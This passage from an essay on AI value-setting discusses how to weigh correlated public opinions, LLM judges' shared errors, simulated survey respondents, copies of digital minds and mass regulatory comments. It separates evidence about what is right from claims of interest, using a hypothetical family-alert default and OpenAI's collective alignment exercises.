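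A record of who influenced whom is more direct evidence of copying. The developer could ask some members for their ratings before their leaders speak and others afterwards. If the agreement appears only afterwards, the leaders probably caused it. Timing alone can mislead, though. Spiro (2026) found this in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of whether language models had influenced forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the forecasters' predictions had moved towards those that language models later gave, with a correlation of 0.20, which looks like influence.

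But both the forecasters and the models had also moved towards what happened. When Spiro controlled for the outcomes, the apparent effect of the models was close to zero and no longer statistically significant. Without that control, forecasters who had moved towards the truth independently would have seemed to be copying the models. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it doesn't rule out some influence.

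To find out whether stakes explain the agreement, the developer needs to compare people whose stakes differ. If members of the large community who have no close relatives favour alerts as strongly as everyone else, personal stakes don't explain their support. If people in other towns who live near ill relatives give the same answers without sharing the community's leaders, their circumstances are the more likely cause.

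Checking that each respondent is one person identifies false accounts and many artificial respondents. But a real person can paste in an answer from a language model. She still has her own stake in the decision, so she counts if answers are treated as claims of interest, but if they are treated as evidence of what is right, the source is the model. If many participants do this, the developer may receive hundreds of answers that come from only one or two models.

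### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to choose the better of two responses. Researchers can test these models on questions with known answers, so correlated errors are easier to measure than in a public consultation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33%. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and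 had different designs.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as on Miller's student tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which it attributes partly to attractive wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't identify which one.

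Two other studies calculated effective numbers with the formula used for the family-alert ratings. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, in 1,000 cases, whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. They gave five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, two styles of prompt each, and compared them with leading commercial models.

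| Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's test, the nine models' majority was right 72% of the time. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had made errors at the same rates but independently. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimates that panels of people would have an effective number of between four and six. However, he took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, which favours people in the comparison because a mistake that most of them shared would count as right.

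A similar problem could affect the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right about 92% of the time. Suppose that 4% of the reference answers were wrong, that all three models were right in those cases, and that their remaining errors were independent. Their measured error correlation would still be about 0.48, because all three would be marked wrong in those cases. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the reference answers barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong reference answers would matter much less. Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't identify why the leading models share errors.

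A higher effective number also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a group of similar judges can do better than a more independent group if its members make fewer mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with the five open-weight ones, the effective number rose to 3.8. But the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same questions.

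Correlations between forecasts need even more careful interpretation. Spiro reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, on 568 questions about events. He calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the model's probability. Because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if events happen half the time and two forecasters pick unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models share a source of error.

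### Simulated respondents

Companies already sell surveys in which language models answer as people with given ages, occupations and opinions. A developer could describe 1,000 residents to a model and get the family-alert ratings in a few minutes. These answers would be evidence of what people like the residents might say, and their value depends on how closely they match those people's real answers.

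In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real person in a survey of 28 European countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each profile. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the average answer of people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person described. Asking the same question again produced only 12% as much variation as there was among real people after accounting for their profiles.

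Some loss of variety is normal in any prediction. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found it in ordinary statistical models trained on a Taiwanese election survey as well as in language models. In the European data, people's profiles explained 19% of the variation in their answers, so always guessing the average answer for each profile would produce only 19% of the human variation. The language models exaggerated the differences between profiles, which amounted to 62% of total human variation for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. They also gave too little variety among people with the same profile.

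*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found a similar pattern in American opinions on abortion. Over 95% of people gave the same answer in 40% of real demographic subgroups, but in 80% of the subgroups that GPT-4 simulated. Two smaller models came closer to the real figure, so the effect depends partly on the model.

Simulated answers can also form combinations that few real people hold. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measured how far real respondents to two American surveys were from the most similar simulated respondent, across 100 questions. With the main settings, all six models did worse than a simple method that drew each answer separately from the real respondents' totals for that question. Some other settings beat that method, but none beat a statistical model that also used the correlations between pairs of questions. Both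 methods had the advantage of using the real answers.

A larger simulated sample doesn't correct such errors. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used GPT-5.4 to simulate each of 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore 30 times. One question asked whether immigration gives asylum to persecuted refugees, with disagreement scored 0 and agreement scored 2. The real respondents averaged 0.52, but the simulated ones averaged 1.76 when the model answered the survey a few questions at a time. A researcher who treated the 60,360 simulated answers as independent would calculate a standard error of at most 0.004 for their average, and so be almost certain of a badly wrong figure.

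If the voices are claims of interest, the missing variety matters as much as the wrong averages. A model that answers as the typical member of the small community would probably leave out a woman with a violent relative, however many residents it simulated. The developer could still use simulations to draft questions or roughly estimate the average stakes. It would then have to multiply that estimate by the number of real residents, since the developer chooses how many simulated ones there are.

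### Copies of a digital mind

Artificial respondents have no claims of their own if nothing can go well or badly for the model that produces them. A conscious digital mind would have claims, and its owner might be able to copy it exactly. Exact copies that receive the same inputs always give the same answer. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so a million copies provide only as much evidence as one. It is harder to decide whether they have one claim or a million.

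Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences or share one, and argues that they have two. Torturing someone doesn't become less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already. Nobody could then cause any new pain if identical experiences counted only once. On that view, a person's experience might also stop merely because her brain had entered a state that had already occurred in a distant galaxy.

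Bostrom also argues from science that identical experiences count separately. In an infinite universe, every possible reading of the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang will occur, including wrong ones. A reading of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 degrees because far more observers get that reading if it is correct. If identical experiences counted only once, right and wrong readings would be equally common, and a reading would no longer support one temperature over another. The argument requires identical observations to count separately, but it doesn't make them separate informants, because someone who already has one copy's answer learns nothing from hearing it again.

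If a claim protects someone from pain, two painful experiences give twice as much reason to prevent it. On that view, the interest reading counts every copy and differs as much as possible from the evidence reading. But Bostrom leaves open whether the two experiences belong to one person or two. Anyone who thinks claims belong to persons rather than experiences also needs a view on that question.

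Counting the copies would also be difficult. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer's wires lengthwise until there are two computers running the same program. He thinks there is one stream of experience if every part has a duplicate but the signals merge again after each step, and two once the halves could respond separately to different inputs. He also argues that some intermediate cases could involve a fractional number of experiences. The number of machines or duplicate parts therefore doesn't settle how many claims there are.

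In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what happens when digital minds have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Mass-produced minds could have such claims because of their numbers, and a single mind could have one because it benefits more from resources than any human does. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two possibilities. Exact copies of an ordinary mind would have such claims only because of their numbers.

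Those numbers could grow quickly. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that people could create digital minds far faster than humans reproduce, and *Digital Minds* warns of a population explosion if there are incentives to create conscious systems. A vote that counted every copy would add an incentive to make more. In the family-alert example, the sum of stakes is +470. An opponent of the default could reverse that result by making 672 copies of a mind that would lose 0.7 from alerts, because their combined loss would be just over 470. Unlike false accounts, the copies would have real stakes, so the total would be correct.

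Giving identical copies less weight would remove the incentive to make them, but only by ignoring pain that is as real as anyone else's. The owner could also easily avoid the rule by giving each copy a slightly different history. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. The norm of one person, one vote assumes that voters can't copy themselves to gain more votes.

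A better response might be to separate protection from voting power. Children's interests count although children don't vote, and their parents get no extra votes. Similarly, a law could protect every copy of a mind from suffering while making all the copies share the original's single vote, so the owner would gain no votes by making more copies. But the owner could still create beings whose interests everybody else had to respect, which may be enough to change a decision.

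Rules about voting therefore require rules about creating digital minds. In the abstract of their paper, posted on Radio Bostrom, Shulman and Bostrom write that failing to respect digital minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, while a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity. They recommend reforming moral norms and institutions and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. How strictly to limit creation depends partly on whether adding happy beings makes the world better, which the interest reading doesn't settle.

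## Whether one weight can serve both purposes

Once a developer knows why 1,000 people agree, it has two sets of weights. One set reflects how much each answer adds to what the developer already knows, and the other reflects how much each person has at stake. A discounting scheme can use only one set, because it multiplies each rating by a single number and adds up the results.

### Where the two sets disagree

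If person *i* gives the rating *xᵢ* and has the weight *wᵢ*, the developer accepts a default when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ* > 0.

Doubling every weight doesn't change any verdict, so only the ratios between weights matter. If the evidence weights and the interest weights have different ratios, they will produce opposite verdicts on some ratings, so no single set of weights can match both on all possible ratings.

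For the family-alert ratings, let *k* be the weight of a person in the small community divided by the weight of a person in the large one. The total is then 540 − 70*k*, and the default passes if *k* is below about 7.7. If stakes are equal, *k* should be 1 for counting claims. In the evidence calculation, with a correlation of 0.1, *k* was about 8.3. The default therefore passes when the ratings are counted as claims and fails when they are treated as evidence, so no single *k* gives the right verdict for both purposes.

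A compromise between the two doesn't avoid this. Suppose the large community favours a default on average and the small one opposes it. The table shows how strong the small community's average opposition can be before the default fails.

| Rule | *k* | Largest opposition, as a multiple of the large community's support |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 9 |
| Discount from the signal argument | 2.9 | 3.1 |
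| Evidence weights | 8.3 | 1.08 |

The evidence reading and the headcount give different verdicts whenever the small community's opposition is between 1.08 and 9 times as strong as the support. Within that range, the signal discount, which is the compromise between them, gives the headcount's verdict when the ratio is 3.1 or less and the evidence verdict when it is higher. Which purpose the compromise serves therefore depends on how strongly the small community objects, when it should depend on whether people were reporting facts or stakes.

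The two sets of weights coincide in some cases. If everyone has an equal stake, both readings give each person the same weight when errors are independent, when they are equally correlated between all pairs of people, or when the communities have the same size and the same internal correlation. If each of the 100 had 8.3 times as much at stake as each of the 900, the evidence weights would also be right for a stake-weighted vote, but only until a decision affected people differently. An egalitarian who wants each community to have equal power would also choose weights close to the evidence weights.

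The weights can also differ without affecting the verdict. If both communities favour a default on average, any set of positive weights gives a verdict in its favour. A developer can often avoid choosing between the readings because people agree, but in those cases the discount doesn't change the verdict either.

### Comments on United States regulations

American federal agencies have decades of experience with correlated voices. Before making a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and consider what is relevant in the replies. Courts also expect it to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. A million copies of the same letter raise no more issues than one copy does.

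The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* (2021) reports over 4 million comments on a 2014 plan to regulate power plants and over 20 million in a 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Some comments came from bots or carried the names of people who had not sent them.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that agencies use software to group identical or nearly identical comments. An agency may post one example of an identical letter, or invite a campaign's organisers to send one letter with many signatures. But any total it reports should include every copy, and if its resources allow, it should also report the number of copies separately.

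Under this approach, the agency reads the argument once, as it should under the evidence reading, and preserves the number of people who sent it. ACUS explains in a footnote that its recommendation doesn't address what consideration, if any, agencies should give to how many comments support a position.

The advice on machine-written comments also separates an argument from its author. Agencies should flag such comments where they can, but they may still rely on one if they disclose it. This is reasonable because an argument can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it. The author matters more for testimony. ACUS notes that a false name reduces a comment's value as information especially when the writer claims first-hand knowledge. A bot's argument that alerts discourage people from confiding could be worth reading, but its story about a sister would be worthless. It is also hard to count software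 among the "interested persons" whom the law invites to comment.

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson thinks agencies give too little weight to the number of comments they receive. In 2011 she observed that they apparently paid mass comments little attention, sometimes acknowledging them but typically not answering them. The comments may still have had some influence, since an agency can be swayed by letters it never answers. In *Should Mass Comments Count?* (2012), Mendelson argues that agencies often have to settle questions of value and should do so in a democratically responsive way. She accepts that comments can't serve as a plebiscite, but argues that a large volume could prompt an agency to consider an issue more carefully, even if each comment only states a preference.

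Mendelson (2012), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, connects this with the claims people make for rulemaking, including that public comment helps make an agency's decision democratic. An official fact sheet, *Public Comments Make a Difference*, tells readers that taking part both improves the quality of regulations and lets officials respond to people's needs, grievances or preferences. An agency that reads each argument once and ignores how many people sent it may improve its regulations, but it will learn little about how many people have a particular need.

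Mendelson's opponents agree with her more than they seem to. A 2017 opinion piece in The Washington Times argued that evidence about investment and other economic effects should carry more weight than a count of comments on net neutrality. It also granted that an extraordinary number of comments should make the agency pay extra attention to the facts and the law. Both sides think a large number of comments should prompt a closer look, but Mendelson wants the agency to consider what people value as well as the facts.

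Other legal scholars have replied that preferences aren't all equal, because some people have thought harder or know more than others. This is a good reason to give an uninformed person's opinion less weight as evidence, but a weaker reason to ignore that person's stake.

Borrowed wording is another common reason for dismissing mass comments. Mendelson (2021), in *Comment from Senior Fellow Nina A Mendelson*, points out that companies regularly hire lawyers to draft their comments, but agencies treat those comments as the companies' own views. She would treat comments from individuals who use a group's wording the same way.

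As with any organised campaign, though, the number of letters doesn't show how many people are affected, and fraud makes it even less reliable. *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public*, a statement from the campaign group Free Press, cites the New York Attorney General's finding that the broadband industry had funded millions of comments against net neutrality rules. It asks agencies not to treat real mass comments like fraudulent ones. Mendelson suggests stopping individuals from filing the same comment repeatedly and making groups disclose that they run a commenting website. Those reforms would make the number a better record of who took part.

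### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a stricter division between values and beliefs, which he calls *futarchy*. Voters or their representatives decide how to measure success. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, then estimate which policy would score higher on that measure, and the government adopts that policy.

For the family-alert default, the 1,000 people might first vote on how many prevented deaths would make up for 1,000 users no longer confiding in the assistant. The developer would use that ratio to score outcomes, then open two betting markets. In the first, bets pay according to next year's score if the developer adopts alerts and are refunded if it doesn't. The second works the same way for keeping alerts off. If bets in the first market imply a higher score than bets in the second, the developer adopts alerts.

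Suppose the markets imply that alerts would prevent 30 deaths and stop 20,000 users from confiding. If voters decided that stopping 1,000 users from confiding is as bad as one death, alerts would score 30 − 20, or +10. If they decided it is as bad as five deaths, alerts would score 30 − 100, or −70. However accurate the forecasts were, the 900 could determine whether the score was positive or negative by choosing the exchange rate.

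The market discounts correlated beliefs without anyone measuring the correlation. Once the price reflects what the large community's news reported, another member who has read the same news has nothing to gain by betting on it. Someone who knows the report is wrong can profit by betting against it, if she has enough money. Wealthy bettors move prices more than poor ones, which may be acceptable in a forecast but would be unfair in a count of claims.

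These prices can mislead the developer about the effects of alerts. If bettors expect the developer to adopt alerts only in a year with many crises, they will predict more deaths in the market for adoption, even if alerts save lives. Deciding some cases at random and settling the bets only on those would help.

Plurality mentions a looser mixture that its contributors used to govern the book itself. They could vote on a decision and also predict its outcome, and they were rewarded if the prediction was correct. If the outcome is only whether a proposal passes, the reward goes to people who know what others think, which in the family-alert case would mostly mean knowing what the 900 think.

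Hanson separates facts from values, but the developer needs to separate evidence from claims of interest, and a moral judgement can be a value in the first division and evidence in the second. The nurse's view that a prevented death outweighs lost trust is a value, so Hanson would have her vote on it. But if the view can be mistaken, it is evidence about what is right, and 50 colleagues who learned it from her add little further evidence. A market can't help here, because no event next year will show who was right about confidentiality and settle which bets to pay.

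### Two questions, two counts

The process of setting an AI system's values could be divided differently, into two steps. The developer would first ask anyone with useful input on the facts and the moral arguments, and discount answers that share a source. It would then ask the people affected what the default would do for them, and count each of them in full, either equally or in proportion to their stakes. Rights would limit which defaults could be considered in the second step.

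The retired nurse would take part only in the first step, because she has no stake. The man with the ill sister could take part in both, and his answers would have a different weight in each. In the first, he might tell the developer how often alerts reach a family in time. In the second, he would say how much such an alert would matter to him.

A simple formula connects the steps. Let *p* be the chance that an alert helps, *b* the benefit to a person if it does, and *c* the cost to that person of having alerts at all. The person's stake is

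*pb* − *c*.

The chance *p* is a matter of fact and, for simplicity, is the same for everyone. Each person has their own values for the other two quantities. The values in the table are invented to fit the two communities' ratings.

| | Large community | Small community |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 900 | 100 |
| Average belief about *p* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Average benefit *b* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average cost *c* | 0.12 | 0.73 |
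| Average rating (*pb* − *c*) | +0.60 | −0.70 |
| Average stake if *p* is 0.56 | +0.384 | −0.674 |
| Total stake if *p* is 0.56 | +345.6 | −67.4 |

First, the developer combines the two beliefs about *p* using the evidence weights of 0.519 and 0.481, which gives about 0.56. A headcount would have given 0.75 and let a question of fact be decided by the large community's news. Second, the developer uses 0.56 to weigh each person's benefits and costs, then adds up the 1,000 resulting stakes. The total is about +278, so the developer accepts the default. The discount reduces the large community's expected gain but not the number of people who would gain.

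The default would fail if *p* were below about 0.22. A trial that measured *p* directly would be more useful than either community's opinion of it.

Moral arguments also belong in the first step. The developer would consider each distinct argument once, however many people sent it, and look for critics who had learned their ethics from different sources. This would produce a view on which effects matter, how to count them, and what the assistant must never do. For example, the developer might conclude that the assistant must never contact a relative whom the user has named as dangerous, however the stakes add up.

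*Apertus* (2025) describes something like the first step for an open language model from Switzerland. The model has a charter of 11 principles for controversial topics, which draws on Swiss and global constitutional norms, and its developers surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with it. The survey measured support for the principles rather than residents' stakes, and the two can differ, since a resident could support privacy in general and still want a call about her brother.

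### How OpenAI used its input

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment exercise didn't separate the two kinds of answer. Participants in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts where the ideal behaviour might be subjective. They ranked four responses to each prompt by their own preference and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses by the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on intended behaviour. According to OpenAI, people agreed with that model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

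The researchers used these gaps to propose changes to the document in two ways. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

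OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a secondary source, names two they didn't adopt. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to individuals, despite substantial support, and deferred a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults. It explained that the study showed individual preferences on specific prompts, which didn't necessarily reflect wider effects such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

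OpenAI therefore used the rankings much as an agency uses public comments, so participants informed the decision but did not make it. Its caution about political persuasion is also defensible if the rankings are treated as claims of interest. A user who wants a tailored message has a claim, but so do the people who would receive thousands of such messages, and nobody had asked participants to answer as recipients. This defense is weakened because staff spoke for the recipients, who were not included in any count.

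OpenAI doesn't report discounting correlated answers. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared, for which most sets of weights give the same result, and left their disagreements to future research. The choice of participants still acted as a weight. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, though presumably a larger share of OpenAI's users. The researchers also didn't take the final proposals back to participants, so nobody affected had a second chance to say what a proposed rule would do to them.

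A follow-up in January 2026 did include a discount. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released criteria that about 1,000 people had rated or written for 986 prompts. Ratings ran from −10 to +10, and a negative score meant that the assistant should avoid something. To score a response, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it satisfies:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼.

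They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rate at +6 on average contributes 6 times the fourth root of 16, or 12, while one that a single person rates at +10 contributes 10. Weighting by headcount would give 96 and 10. For groups of 900 and 100, the fourth roots are 5.5 and 3.2, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, which lies between the 9 to 1 of a headcount and the 1.1 to 1 of the evidence weights.

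The number of raters is a poor measure for either purpose. Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each criterion that a participant wrote has exactly one rater, even though it might express a worry that hundreds share. The researchers' own criteria have more raters because the researchers showed them to more people. The fourth root also gives 16 people who reached a view separately the same weight as 16 who read it in one newspaper.

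Hitzig and colleagues present the score as a research tool and say that no single way of combining preferences is correct. In a second study, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. This shows that the score reflects preferences to some degree, but it can't show whether the preferred response was right or good for the people it affected.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that AI companies have explored democratic input to alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. OpenAI's 2025 changes are a partial exception.

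### Questions that mix fact, morality and interest

The two-step design depends on a developer being able to tell which step a question belongs to, but many questions about an assistant's conduct don't fit neatly into one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people define even truthfulness in varying and conflicting ways, though nearly everyone seems to value it. People also openly disagreed about how strict an assistant's safety limits should be. Someone who asks for stricter limits may be predicting harm, condemning it, or worrying about her own children.

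A defender can reply that the design only has to separate questions, not people or topics. A developer can ask someone who wants stricter limits what she expects to happen without them, whether it would be wrong, and whether it would happen to her. The criteria in CoVal show that people can be this specific. For a prompt about universal basic income, participants wanted the assistant to cite real trials, which concerns accuracy, and not to hint that poorer people are lazy, which concerns how it treats them.

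This reply works less well for *c* in the family-alert example. The small community's average of 0.73 might measure how much alerts would harm its members, or it might be their opinion of how much confidentiality matters for anyone. If the numbers are stakes, the total is +278 and the default passes. If they are opinions about the value of alerts to people in general, the evidence weights apply to the averages of +0.384 and −0.674, the result is about −0.13, and the default fails, even though everyone uses the same estimate of *p*.

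The developer could follow up by asking the 100 whether they would still object if alerts applied only to families in which everyone wanted them. People who were reporting their own stakes would have no reason to object, while people who think alerts are wrong in themselves might. For people whose answers fit neither description, the developer could calculate the result both ways. If the verdict is the same, it doesn't have to classify them. Otherwise, the disagreement is about what confidentiality is worth and to whom, and the developer should examine that question directly instead of leaving it implicit in a weight.

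A single discounted tally also mixes evidence of what is right with claims of interest, so any weight given to an answer implies a decision about how much of it is evidence.

### Deciding how to count

The other objection concerns the second step. Whether to add up stakes, give each community equal power or protect whoever would lose most is a moral question. People's opinions about it are evidence and can share errors, so the discount that the design kept out of the count seems to apply when choosing the counting rule.

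The discount does return, but it applies to opinions about how to count people's claims, not to the claims themselves. Suppose the developer discounts opinions about counting rules that come from one tradition, and concludes that every affected person should count equally. It then has to give the claims of all 900 people full weight, even though it gave their opinions about the rule less. The developer doesn't need an endless series of votes on how to weigh votes, because how much weight to give opinions about the rule is a question about accuracy, and the answer depends on how people came to hold them.

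People's interests can distort their opinions about how to count. If the developer asks the 1,000 people after they have seen the ratings, the 900 will probably favour a headcount and the 100 equal power for each community. Each group could sincerely believe in the rule that suits it. The developer would probably get better evidence by asking about an invented dispute without telling people which side they would be on.

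OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that even a sufficiently capable AI system couldn't work out the rule by itself, because intelligence alone doesn't settle trade-offs between values, where there is often no morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. One answer may still be correct, but because people disagree about which, they need some way to contest the answer a developer adopts.

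A critic can also object that the developer has no right to make the choice, however carefully it weighs the evidence. An American agency acts under laws that Congress passed, and courts can check whether it answered serious comments. A company that chooses a counting rule has no such legal mandate or court review. Letting the public choose doesn't fully solve the problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes of Collective Constitutional AI that the chosen principles would govern the model even for users who disagreed with them. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the limits of its own exercise, partly because people find automated steps harder to interpret. Publishing the counting rule and the reasons for it would let people challenge the rule but wouldn't give them the power to change it.

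A developer that is still unsure how to count can look for a default that passes under more than one rule. With *p* at 0.56, family alerts pass if the developer adds up stakes but fail if it gives each community equal power, because the small community's average loss is larger than the large community's average gain. Suppose that alerting only a contact the user has chosen would be worth an average of +0.25 to the 900 and +0.05 to the 100. Its total would be 230, which is 48 less than the original default's. A developer certain that it should add up stakes would keep the original, but one with serious doubts could reasonably give up the 48 for a default that benefits both communities on average.
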